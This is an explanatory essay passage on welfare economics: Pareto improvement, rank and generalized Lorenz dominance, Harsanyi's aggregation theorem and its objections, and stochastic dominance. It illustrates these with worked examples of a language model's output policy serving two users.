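A change *passes* a function if the function ranks the new profile at least as high as the baseline. It passes a class of functions if it passes every function in the class.

### Some functions have to go

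If every possible social welfare function is allowed, no change counts as better under all of them. Any real change alters somebody's utility, say Ana's. One possible social welfare function is Ana's utility, and another is minus Ana's utility. Whichever way her utility moves, one of these two functions falls.

The usual remedy is to admit only nondecreasing functions, under which one person's gain alone never lowers social welfare. This excludes malice, but it also excludes the view, held by some people, that only equality matters. Bellù and Liberati (2005) give an example in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a teaching module for the Food and Agriculture Organization. They start from the incomes 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and cut the highest to 13. Incomes become more equal, though nobody gains. Someone who cared only about equality would welcome the cut, so their social welfare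 function is not nondecreasing.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, suggest that an observer may need to correct people's preferences before combining them. Suppose several people jointly own something and have equal claims to what it yields. If one of them is very altruistic, everyone may prefer an unequal split to an equal one, but d'Aspremont and Gevers would not consider the unequal split fair. Requiring a function to be nondecreasing therefore makes most sense when the utilities measure things that ought to count.

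### Why nobody may lose

A change passes every nondecreasing social welfare function exactly when nobody's utility falls.

One direction follows from the definition. If nobody loses, we can get from the old profile to the new one by raising one person's utility at a time. A nondecreasing function doesn't fall at any of these steps, so it doesn't fall overall.

Conversely, suppose a change passes every nondecreasing function. Ana's utility is one such function, since it rises when she gains and stays the same when only others gain. The change passes it, so Ana does not lose. The same argument applies to everyone else, so nobody loses.

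The proof lets us make one check per person instead of testing infinitely many functions. A passes because Ana and Dan gain and the other two neither gain nor lose. B and C fail because Dan loses, and D fails because Ana loses.

A change "passes" if it doesn't lower the value of any function. We can't require it to raise all of them, because a function that gives every profile the same value is also nondecreasing. If we admit only functions that rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses, then every Pareto improvement counts as strictly better.

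The result still holds if we exclude functions like "Ana's utility", which ignore three of the four people, and allow only weighted sums that give everyone a positive weight. If a change makes someone worse off, their loss outweighs everyone else's gains when their weight is large enough. Under B, Ana gains 6, Ben gains 2, Cleo loses 2 and Dan loses 5. If Dan's weight is 1.3 and everyone else's is 1, the weighted sum falls by 0.5. With everyone else's weight still at 1, the sum falls under C once Dan's weight exceeds 2, and under D once Ana's exceeds 6.

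Weighted sums are also continuous and separable, so requiring those properties doesn't help B, C or D either. A change that makes someone worse off can count as better under every allowed function only if we limit how differently a function may treat different people. Sen's bounds on the weights are one such limit, and symmetry is another.

### Symmetric functions and rank dominance

Reversing the baseline gives (8, 6, 4, 2), which swaps Ana's utility with Dan's and Ben's with Cleo's. Every symmetric function ranks this profile equal to the baseline. B is the reversed profile with one more unit for Dan, so every function that is both symmetric and nondecreasing ranks B at least as high as the baseline.

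The general condition is *rank dominance*, which means that every position from worst-off to best-off is at least as good as before, whoever holds it. Sorted from lowest to highest, B is (3, 4, 6, 8), which is at least as high as (2, 4, 6, 8) in every position. Saposnik (1981) proved in *Rank-dominance in income distributions* that this condition holds exactly when every nondecreasing symmetric function ranks the new distribution at least as high as the old one.

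The proof is similar to the one about persons. Sorting the utilities does not change the value of a symmetric function, so if no position in the sorted list falls, a symmetric nondecreasing function cannot fall. Conversely, the lowest utility, the second-lowest utility and so on are each symmetric nondecreasing functions, so a change that lowers no such function cannot lower any position.

Saposnik also showed that the test stays the same if we admit only sums f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ) with a common increasing f. We can see this by counting the people who reach some threshold. The count is a sum to which each person contributes 1 or 0, and rank dominance means that it doesn't fall for any threshold. C fails the test because one person has at least 8 at the baseline and nobody does afterwards.

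Philosophers and economists also call this condition the Suppes–Sen principle, after Patrick Suppes and Sen. Under this principle, one profile is at least as good as another if some reassignment of names would leave nobody worse off. The principle extends the Pareto criterion, and d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that it requires comparisons between people. Suppose we divide all of Ana's utilities by 4, which changes nothing about her preferences. The baseline becomes (0.5, 4, 6, 8) and B becomes (2, 6, 4, 3). The second-lowest utility now falls from 4 to 3, so B fails. A still passes, as it would under any rescaling. B's passing is therefore meaningful only if we can say that Ana's new level matches Dan's old one.

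### Protecting positions instead of persons

Under B, Cleo falls from 6 to 4 and Dan from 8 to 3. A vote among the four people would end in a tie, yet no symmetric function ranks B below the baseline. Rank dominance guarantees that someone will have at least 8 after the change, but not that it will be Dan.

Saposnik defends the focus on positions with Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people judge a society without knowing their place in it. Someone who expects the lowest place will compare only the lowest values. If every place seems equally likely, the baseline is a lottery with a one-in-four chance each of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and B is the same lottery with the 2 replaced by a 3. Anyone who prefers more to less would choose B. First-order stochastic dominance, a test for comparing gambles, is based on this reasoning. Researchers also apply the test to one person's ranking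 of possible outputs.

Pivato gives another reason for ignoring names. In his model, a complete description of someone's state includes their personality, memories and desires, so if two people trade complete states, only the labels have changed. But under B, Dan remains himself. He has 3 and remembers having had 8. A defender of symmetry can reply that if his disappointment matters, the 3 should already include it. The disagreement is then about whether a loss matters in itself, beyond how well off it leaves someone.

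The difference matters most when people have a claim to what they have now, or when their consent is needed. Dan might have taken out a mortgage based on his old income, and Ana's gain doesn't help him pay it. A user who has built a workflow around a language model is in a similar position when an update makes the model better for other users but worse for that user. Repeated changes can make the problem worse, because each can pass the test while imposing new losses on particular people. Pareto improvements never leave anyone worse off than they were at the start, however many are made.

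Whether particular people lose matters less when people take turns in the different positions, because losses in one period are likely to be made up in another. If we compare France with Japan, or people living in 1900 with people living today, the two profiles belong to different people, so we can compare only positions.

### Adding inequality aversion

Symmetric functions include some that favour people who already have a lot. The power mean with p = 2, for example, ranks profiles by their sums of squares. Those sums are 120 for the baseline and 117 for C, so C fails, even though Ana gains 2 and Dan loses only 1. To exclude these functions, we can also require inequality aversion in the weak Pigou–Dalton sense, meaning that a transfer to a worse-off person never lowers welfare.

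The test then becomes *generalized Lorenz dominance*: for every k, the k lowest utilities add up to at least as much as before. We sort each profile from lowest to highest and compare the running totals:

| | Lowest | Two lowest | Three lowest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 13 | 22 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

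A, B and C pass, and D fails on the first two totals.

The condition is necessary because each running total, the sum of the k lowest utilities, is a social welfare function. It is nondecreasing and symmetric, and a transfer to a worse-off person never lowers it. A change that counts as better under every function with these properties therefore cannot lower any running total.

The condition is sufficient because any change that meets it can be broken into steps that no admissible function ranks as a loss. To reach C, we first give Dan 1 more, which produces (2, 4, 6, 9) and hurts nobody. We then move 2 from Dan to Ana, which produces C, (4, 4, 6, 7).

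The same method works for any number of people. We sort both profiles from lowest to highest and treat the new one as the target. If its total is higher, we add the difference to the highest utility in the old profile. Then we go up from the bottom to the first position that is above its target, and take the nearest lower position that is below its target. There must be one, because the target's running totals are never lower than the old profile's. We transfer utility from the higher position to the lower until one of them reaches its target. Every position between them already matches its target, so the transfer doesn't reverse anyone's order. Each transfer permanently brings at least one position to its target, so with n people, n − 1 transfers are enough.

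The name comes from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income received by the poorest 10 per cent, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. The mathematics is older than its use in welfare economics. According to Magdalou's *A model of social welfare improving transfers* (2021), G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya proved the central theorem for profiles with equal totals by 1934. Trannoy and Weymark's *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (2007) credits Tomić with a 1949 theorem that covers unequal totals for a fixed population.

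In 1970 Anthony Atkinson brought the idea into mainstream economics, a year after similar work by Serge-Christophe Kolm. He showed that, for a fixed total income, one distribution has a higher Lorenz curve than another exactly when it is ranked higher by every welfare function that applies the same increasing, strictly concave function to each person's income and adds up the results. Strictly concave means that each further unit of income adds less than the one before. Foster and colleagues call this result surprising, because economists had mostly regarded the Lorenz curve as a description of inequality. According to Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The measurement of welfare change*, Partha Dasgupta, Sen and David Starrett extended the result in 1973 to inequality-averse functions that are not sums, and Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani later extended it independently to distributions with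 different means.

Shorrocks and Kakwani did this by multiplying the Lorenz curve by mean income, which turns shares into amounts. In another example from Bellù and Liberati, the middle person's income in their five-person group rises from 9 to 11. Nobody loses, but the share of the two poorest drops from 20 per cent to about 19. The ordinary Lorenz curves cross, so they can't rank the two distributions. The generalized curves do not cross, because the two poorest people still receive the same amount.

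A narrower class of functions can give the same test. The generalized Gini functions are enough, because they are weighted sums of the running totals, but the power means with p at most 1 are not. All of these power means rank (2.1, 3.8, 7, 9) above the baseline, even though the sum of the two lowest utilities falls from 6 to 5.9. Someone who accepts the axioms that lead to the power means can therefore approve changes that fail generalized Lorenz dominance.

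Rank dominance only requires that we can compare people's utility levels, but this test also requires that we can compare their gains. If we square everyone's utilities, all the levels stay in order, but C's total goes from higher (21 against 20) to lower (117 against 120), so C no longer passes.

### The average alone

If the average is the only admissible function, a change passes exactly when it does not lower the mean. D now passes and has the highest mean, 6.25, even though Ana, who was already worst off, loses half her utility.

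D ranks above the baseline under the average and also under every other power mean with p between about 0.04 and 1. But it lowers the Nash product from 384 to 364 and the minimum from 2 to 1. Both of these functions are symmetric and inequality-averse, so D is not better than the baseline under every symmetric, inequality-averse function.

Each class of functions lies inside the one above it:

| Admissible functions | What must not fall | Steps that make up a passing change | Passing changes |
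|---|---|---|---|
| All nondecreasing | anyone's utility | gains | A |
| Those that are also symmetric | the utility at any position | gains, swaps of utility levels | A, B |
| Those that are also inequality-averse | the sum of the k lowest, for any k | gains, swaps, transfers to worse-off people | A, B, C |
| Average alone | the mean | gains, transfers in any direction | A, B, C, D |

Magdalou proved a general version of the link between functions and steps for symmetric functions. The theorem starts with a chosen set of steps, such as gains or transfers to worse-off people. Under a technical condition, a change counts as better under every symmetric function that treats those steps as improvements exactly when a sequence of them leads from the old profile to the new one. The theorem covers outcomes measured in whole units, such as cents, and extends to cases where each person has several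 outcomes, such as income and health.

The mean belongs to all four classes, so a change that lowers it fails every test. The minimum belongs to the first three, so a change that makes the worst-off position worse can pass only the fourth test.

Two changes can both pass the test against the baseline even though generalized Lorenz dominance doesn't rank either above the other. C has higher running totals than A for the one, two and three lowest utilities, but A has the higher total for all four, 22 against 21. Someone choosing between them therefore still needs a particular social welfare function. A change also fails the test if any running total is even slightly below the baseline's, though approximate versions allow small shortfalls.

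Bossert and Dutta ask when one change improves welfare by more than another. Agreement on this is harder to reach than agreement that both changes are improvements. They find that all generalized Gini functions agree exactly when one change adds at least as much as the other to every running total. No larger class of strictly inequality-averse functions can agree in this way, even if one change adds at least as much as the other at every position.

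### How often the tests decide real comparisons

*Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions* (Bishop, Formby and Thistle, 1991) applied rank dominance and generalized Lorenz dominance to national income distributions from two international data sets. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that rank dominance decided about 75 to 78 per cent of the pairs of countries, and generalized Lorenz dominance about 82 to 84 per cent. Japan, for example, ranked above 16 other countries, but the test could not rank it against 9 more.

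In *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993) compared ten Western countries, using statistical tests to allow for sampling error. Rank dominance ranked just over half of the pairs of countries, and generalized Lorenz dominance ranked about another 25 per cent. When they studied poverty by comparing only the lower parts of the distributions, they ranked up to 98 per cent of pairs. The lower rate for whole distributions may reflect both the statistical tests and the choice of countries, since rich countries with similar incomes are harder to rank. More recently, Beach and Davidson (2025) developed new statistical tests for both kinds of dominance and applied them to Canadian census data.

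These rates are surprisingly high for rankings that require so many functions to agree, but they don't measure how often a reform passes. A pair counts as decided whichever country comes out ahead, while a reform passes only if the new distribution ranks at least as high as the old one. The studies also compare positions in different populations, so they can't show how often a change leaves no individual worse off. Even within one country, two separate surveys can show that every position improved but not whether anyone moved to a lower one. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find that out.

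Countries also differ in size, so economists compare incomes by percentile instead of by individual rank, which amounts to measuring welfare per head. Trannoy and Weymark give the example of a poor country whose average income falls slightly while its population grows and its inequality stays the same. This is a loss under generalized Lorenz dominance, however many people are added, but someone who cares about total welfare may disagree.

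Moore objects that generalized Lorenz dominance gives too little weight to equality, because it never contradicts a rule that ranks countries by mean income and uses inequality only to break ties. But the test never contradicts leximin either, which puts the worst-off first, so this objection is weak. The test agrees with both rules because it ranks only those pairs on which they and every other admissible function agree. Moore also reports that Bishop, Formby and Thistle attributed much of the test's ability to rank countries to a preference for higher incomes instead of a preference for equality. That is a fair description of their results, in which adding inequality aversion allowed the test to rank only about 7 per cent more pairs. Moore proposes an index that ranks every pair instead. Its parameter, like the p of the power means, moves it from the average to the minimum. The user has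 to choose this parameter, a choice these tests were meant to avoid.

All these studies measure income, which is not the same as utility. If everyone gets the same utility from a given income, and more income is always better, rank dominance in incomes carries over to utilities. Generalized Lorenz dominance carries over too if each extra unit of income also adds no more utility than the one before. But a reform can change prices as well as incomes. Foster and colleagues construct an example in which one rich person gives a little to one of two poor people and much more to the other. Incomes become more equal, but the poor spend all their extra money on one good, and its relative price rises by a sixth. The utilities change from (600, 600, 610) to about (593, 601, 608). The poor person who received the small gift ends up worse off, and all three running totals of utility fall.

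## Is improvement for everyone a stronger aim than the highest average utility?

The rule that nobody may lose is a stricter test of a single change than the rule that average utility may not fall. But it may not be the better aim, because a policy can pass this test and still have a much lower average than another available policy.

Suppose a language model has three possible outputs, which its two users value as follows:

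| Output | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |

The baseline policy gives a and b equally often, so the utility profile is (5, 0.5) and the sum is 5.5. Always giving a raises the sum to 10, the highest available, but lowers Ben's utility from 0.5 to 0.

### Harsanyi's case for the average

Someone who aims for the highest average accepts Ben's loss, and for a long time utilitarians had little to say about why he should. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's gains and losses but never explained why they should add. John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. It concerns *prospects*, which are lotteries over outcomes, and it makes three assumptions:

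- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it is socially better.

Under expected utility theory, the value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The most important axiom here is *independence*: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better.

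Harsanyi's theorem states that, under these assumptions, society ranks prospects by a weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ of people's expected utilities, with every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little more than a coin. Give each person's worst outcome the utility 0 and their best outcome 1. Let V(x, y) be the social utility when Ana has x and Ben has y, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

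- Heads gives (x, y) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (x, 0) and tails gives (0, y).

Under either coin toss, Ana has an even chance of x or 0, and Ben has an even chance of y or 0. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so ex ante Pareto implies that society is indifferent too. The two expected social utilities are therefore equal, which gives V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

We still need to find V(x, 0). For Ana, having x for certain is as good as having her best outcome with probability x and her worst otherwise. Ben has 0 either way, so society is indifferent again, and V(x, 0) = x × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives V(0, y) = y × V(0, 1). If we write w₁ for V(1, 0) and w₂ for V(0, 1), then V(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y.

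The proof excludes concern for equality at the step that treats the two coin tosses as equally good. If x and y are both 1, the first toss always leaves Ana and Ben equal, while the second always leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself can prefer the first toss, even though neither Ana nor Ben prefers it. That person has to reject ex ante Pareto for risky prospects, as several philosophers do.

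This proof also assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi's own proof made the same assumption without stating it. A model that gives both users the same output can't do this, but the theorem still holds. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove it with linear algebra. If we add a fourth output d to the example, worth 2 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, an even chance of c or d gives the profile (5, 0.5), as does an even chance of a or b. Everyone is indifferent between these lotteries, so society must be too, and the social utilities satisfy V(a) + V(b) = V(c) + V(d). We can always find two weights and a constant that fit the social utilities of a, b and c, and the equation then makes the same formula hold for d.

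The strength of the Pareto assumption determines which signs the weights can have. Harsanyi's original version only requires society to be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. Danan and colleagues note in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* that the weights can then have any sign. If society must also rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative.

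Small violations of the Pareto assumption have little effect. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a planner who may go against unanimous preferences, but only by choosing an option at most ε better on the planner's own scale. The planner's utility function is then within ε/2 of some weighted sum.

Harsanyi had also argued, in 1953, that a moral judgement is one we would make if we had an equal chance of being anyone. An observer who is equally likely to be Ana or Ben, and who takes on that person's tastes, values output a at (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and the baseline at 2.75. An observer who maximises expected utility therefore maximises the equally weighted average. Ben knows that he is Ben, so he doesn't share the observer's reason for choosing a.

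### Diamond's objection: a fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second assumption in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with two patients who equally need the only available kidney and have waited equally long. If giving it to either patient is equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving it to the first patient. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

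Harsanyi replied in 1975 that accidents of birth are already a lottery that decides much of what we get, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. If artificial randomness had moral value, reshuffling people's genes at random would be better than leaving them as they are, which hardly anyone believes. A related objection is that a planner who prefers tossing a coin to giving the kidney to the first patient should also prefer tossing it again once that patient has won, and so on forever.

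Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer the second objection with an example. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. The planner maximises the product of expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. Once the coin has landed, a planner who started afresh would drop this plan, because splitting the money gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24 and giving it all to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30. Epstein and Segal's planner still judges by the chances that both people had before the toss, and so keeps to the plan and has no reason to toss the coin again.

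The same view of past chances weakens Harsanyi's point about nature, because people who have already had a fair chance need not have a claim to another. But it also implies that what is best now depends on events that could have happened and didn't, which many decision theorists find hard to accept. Compromise is difficult too, since even very weak requirements of this kind of fairness conflict with the independence axiom, according to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*.

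The philosopher John Broome defends expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. He treats receiving a kidney after a fair draw and receiving it through favouritism as different outcomes, so the coin toss can have better outcomes and a higher expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but point out that we still need a way to redescribe them without contradiction. Broome's reply also makes the theorem less informative, because the more ideas of fairness we build into people's utilities, the less we learn from being told to add those utilities up.

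Bradley and Stefánsson explore giving up expected utility for the patients as well. A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of the two patients and the chance is worth 0.6, the coin toss has a total value of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one of them outright. Even a planner who adds up everyone's good then prefers the toss. They find that the most popular alternatives to expected utility theory give this result only under rather contrived assumptions. It follows more naturally if people value the chances themselves.

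### Sen's objection: what the numbers measure

Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Its utilities describe choices under risk, and the proof does not connect them to how well someone's life is going.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One outcome gives two people a well-being of 5 each, and another gives one person 10 and the other 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, but the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second, so a planner who follows the theorem prefers the equal outcome. Such a planner is a *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to gains for worse-off people. On this reading, Harsanyi linked attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Utilitarianism follows if it is right to be risk-neutral about well-being, and prioritarianism follows if it is right to be cautious.

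Harsanyi thought that Sen was quarrelling about words. He argued that a planner who always maximises a weighted sum of these utilities acts as a utilitarian, and that refusing to call the utilities "welfare" only disguises this. Greaves argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. She argues that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no fixed quantity that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to measure. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". That seems right if well-being has no natural scale. Someone who thinks they can tell by introspection that one gain in well-being is twice as large as another will not be satisfied by this argument.

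Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close the gap formally. They imagine an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, as Bentham would have. If this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's assumptions, and people's preferences are diverse enough, then the well-being numbers must also be valid utilities for choices under risk, and every other observer who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions must maximise a weighted sum of well-being. The result depends heavily on the assumption that such an extension exists. In the square-root example it doesn't, because the theorem would require the observer to prefer the equal outcome to the unequal one even though both have the same total well-being.

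Sen's objection matters less when we compare policies by expected utility, since those utilities already describe how people rank lotteries. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a future AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more. The post warns that intuitions about distributing good things may not carry over to distributing utility, and advises designers to give up an intuition about equality if it conflicts with the axioms. The warning is sound, because a preference for spreading money evenly may only reflect that money matters more to the poor. But the advice is hasty, since Diamond's intuition is a reason to doubt one of the axioms.

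### Weights and beliefs

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so we still have to compare Ana's utility with Ben's. Peitler and Schlag derive equal weights after rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. To do so, they relax either Arrow's independence condition or his unstated assumption that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which others are available.

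The theorem also requires people to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that when the probabilities are known, society can both respect unanimous preferences between prospects and judge final outcomes consistently, but that this isn't possible in general when people have their own beliefs. For example, suppose an update will turn the profile (6, 6) into either (8, 2) or (2, 8). Ana is 90 per cent sure of the first and Ben is 90 per cent sure of the second. Each expects 7.4 and supports the update, yet the total falls from 12 to 10 whoever is right. This problem doesn't arise for a policy whose output probabilities everybody knows.

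### Improvement and efficiency are different properties

Improvement compares a policy with the baseline, person by person. Pareto efficiency compares it with every available policy. A policy can have either property without the other:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Who loses? | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (a or b, evenly) | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | nobody | no |
| Half baseline, half c | 6.5 | 0.65 | 7.15 | nobody | no |
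| Always c | 8 | 0.8 | 8.8 | nobody | yes |
| Always a | 10 | 0 | 10 | Ben | yes |
| Highest minimum (b 88%, c 12%) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.95 | Ana | yes |

The policy with the highest average utility is always Pareto efficient, because any policy that made someone better off and nobody worse off would have a higher average. But here the highest-average policy hurts Ben, as the single-line answer did in the tap example.

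Aiming for the highest minimum utility doesn't protect everyone either. It raises Ben's utility from 0.5 to 0.98 but cuts Ana's from 5 to 0.98. A rule that depends only on the new utility profile can't guarantee that each person keeps at least what they had before.

Conversely, the even mix of the baseline and c makes both users better off, but always giving c would make them better off still. A developer who promises only that no user will be made worse off can keep that promise by keeping the baseline, even when c is available.

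Improvement for everyone is thus a stronger aim in that it requires each person to gain, but it needn't achieve a higher total. Peitler and Schlag give an example in which the total rises while one group loses. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If a regulator requires one price for everybody, the monopolist charges $30. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by $18,750 for adults and falls by $7,500 for students. The total rises by $11,250, so adults could pay the students enough to leave both groups better off, but such payments are rarely made in practice.

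People often argue for judging by the total because this kind of compensation is possible. The argument is weaker for a language model, because Ana can't hand Ben part of the value she gets from output a. The developer can compensate him only by changing the policy, for example by sometimes giving output c.

### Why efficient policies maximise weighted sums

A policy is a lottery over outputs, so we can mix any two policies by choosing between them at random. If we follow the first with probability t and the second otherwise, each user's expected utility is t times their expected utility under the first plus (1 − t) times their expected utility under the second. On a graph with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, these mixtures form the line segment between the two policies. The set of achievable profiles is therefore *convex*, meaning it contains the whole segment between any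 two of its points. In the example, it is a triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 1) and (8, 0.8).

For any efficient policy, the profiles that would be better for everyone also form a convex set, and none of them is achievable. When two convex sets don't overlap, we can always draw a flat boundary between them (a line for two people, a plane for three). The slope of this boundary gives each person a weight. No weight is negative, since otherwise a large enough gain for that person would move a better profile across the boundary. Every achievable profile lies on or below the boundary, so none has a higher weighted sum than the efficient policy. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* uses a similar argument to prove Harsanyi's theorem.

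Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights is efficient, for the same reason that the average-maximiser is.

In the example, if Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is w, the weighted sums are 10 for a, w for b and 8 + 0.8w for c. So a is best when w is below 2.5, c when it is between 2.5 and 40, and b when it is above 40. When w is exactly 2.5, a and c tie with each other and with every mixture of the two.

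Lotteries are essential here. Suppose three outputs give two users utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the model must always give the same one. The third output is then efficient, but no weighted sum selects it, because the output that gives 10 to a user with at least half the total weight has a higher sum. If the model can use a lottery, an even mix of the first two outputs gives (5, 5) on average, which is better for both users than (4, 4), so the third output is no longer efficient.

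This result doesn't make every efficient choice utilitarian. Harsanyi's theorem requires a single set of weights for all comparisons, while here the weights can differ from one efficient policy to the next. In the example, someone who maximises the Nash product chooses c, which also maximises the weighted sum with w = 10. With other outputs available, the same person might choose a policy that maximises the weighted sum only under quite different weights.

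### The highest average with nobody losing

We can combine the two aims by choosing the policy with the highest average among those that leave nobody below the baseline. The result is always efficient, because any Pareto improvement on it would also leave nobody below the baseline and would have a higher average, so we would have chosen that policy instead.

In the example, Ana must keep at least 5 and Ben at least 0.5. Output a gives the highest sum, so we want as much of it as Ben's minimum allows. For each unit that Ben gains, Ana loses 2.5 if we replace a with c and 10 if we replace it with b, so we use c. If the model gives c with probability q and a otherwise, Ben has 0.8q, which reaches 0.5 at q = 0.625. The best policy therefore gives a with probability 0.375 and c with probability 0.625. Ana has 8.75, Ben has 0.5, and the sum is 9.25.

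Protecting Ben lowers the sum by 0.75 compared with always giving a, but still achieves 3.75 of the possible 4.5 gain. Always giving c is also a Pareto improvement on the baseline, with a sum of 8.8.

Without c, the constraint permits no change, because giving a more often hurts Ben and giving it less often hurts Ana. The sum stays at 5.5, although 10 is possible. How much the constraint lowers the achievable sum therefore depends heavily on whether both users find some output nearly as good as their favourite.

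What the constraint allows also depends on the baseline. If the model initially always gave b, Ben would already have his best output, and the constraint would block every change, even with c available. Ana would stay at 0 to spare Ben a loss of 0.2. This case is awkward for defenders of the constraint and supports Arrow's doubt about giving the status quo special ethical standing.

The combined aim also leaves the gains very unequal. Ana receives all of them, because raising Ben's utility by one unit lowers Ana's by 2.5 and the sum by 1.5. At the other extreme, giving b with probability 0.375 and c otherwise leads to (5, 0.875), where Ben receives all the gains. Both policies are efficient and hurt nobody, so choosing between them again requires comparing Ana's utility with Ben's.

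With a weight of 2.5 on Ben's utility, the constrained policy maximizes the weighted sum, but so does always giving a, which leaves Ben with nothing. We therefore have to impose Ben's minimum separately.

The combined aim also conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions. It ranks c above a because a leaves Ben below his baseline. By the independence axiom, c must then rank above any mixture of c and a. Yet the combined aim prefers the mixture with 0.375 of a, which has a sum of 9.25, compared with 8.8 for c. A utilitarian will see this as an inconsistency. A defender of the constraint can reply that it applies to what Ben can expect from the whole policy, so how much of a is acceptable depends on what else he receives. The disagreement is much like the one over Diamond's coin toss.

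Ben's expected utility is also an average over many answers. Under the constrained policy he never receives b, his favourite output, and his expected utility stays at 0.5 only because c is worth 0.8 to him. If c were worth 0.7, his expected utility would be 0.4375 and he would be worse off than before. He would rank b first, c second and a last in both cases, so a developer who knew only his ranking couldn't tell whether the change had hurt him.

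## What can be guaranteed when only people's rankings are known?

A developer will rarely know how much each output is worth to Ben. Ben can easily rank them b, c, a, but he may not be able to say how much he values c. Schools and universities that assign places or rooms by lottery face the same problem. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez explain in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* that such lotteries usually use rankings because it is hard to find out how people compare one lottery with another.

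A utility function *fits* a person's ranking if it gives every output a higher number than the outputs ranked below it. Infinitely many functions fit Ben's ranking, but some changes to a policy are safe for him under all of these functions, and we can recognise those changes from the ranking alone.

### A test for one person

One policy *stochastically dominates* another for a given person if, for every k, it gives that person's top k outputs at least as much probability. For Ben, we compare the probability of b, and then the probability of b or c:

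| Policy | b | b or c |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (a or b, evenly) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a 37.5%, c 62.5% | 0 | 0.625 |
| b or c, evenly | 0.5 | 1 |

The even mix of b and c dominates the baseline for Ben, but the mix of a and c doesn't, because he loses any chance of his favourite.

The test is exact: a new policy dominates the old one for a person if and only if the person's expected utility does not fall under any utility function that fits their ranking. To prove this, number the outputs from best to worst, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₘ, and let Pₖ be the probability that the output is among the top k. Then

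expected utility = uₘ + (u₁ − u₂)P₁ + (u₂ − u₃)P₂ + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)Pₘ₋₁.

Whatever the output, a person gets at least uₘ. For each k < m, they also get an additional uₖ − uₖ₊₁ if the output is among their top k, which happens with probability Pₖ.

Every step has a positive height. If no Pₖ falls, expected utility therefore can't fall, and if some Pₖ also rises, expected utility rises.

Conversely, suppose that some Pₖ falls by d. We choose a fitting utility function in which the step at k has height 1 and all the other steps add up to less than d. The fall in Pₖ lowers expected utility by d. No probability rises by more than 1, so the other steps add less than d, and expected utility falls overall. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2026) uses a similar construction in its proofs.

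Rank dominance applies the same arithmetic to the positions of different people. Here we consider only one person's outputs, so we don't have to compare utility between people.

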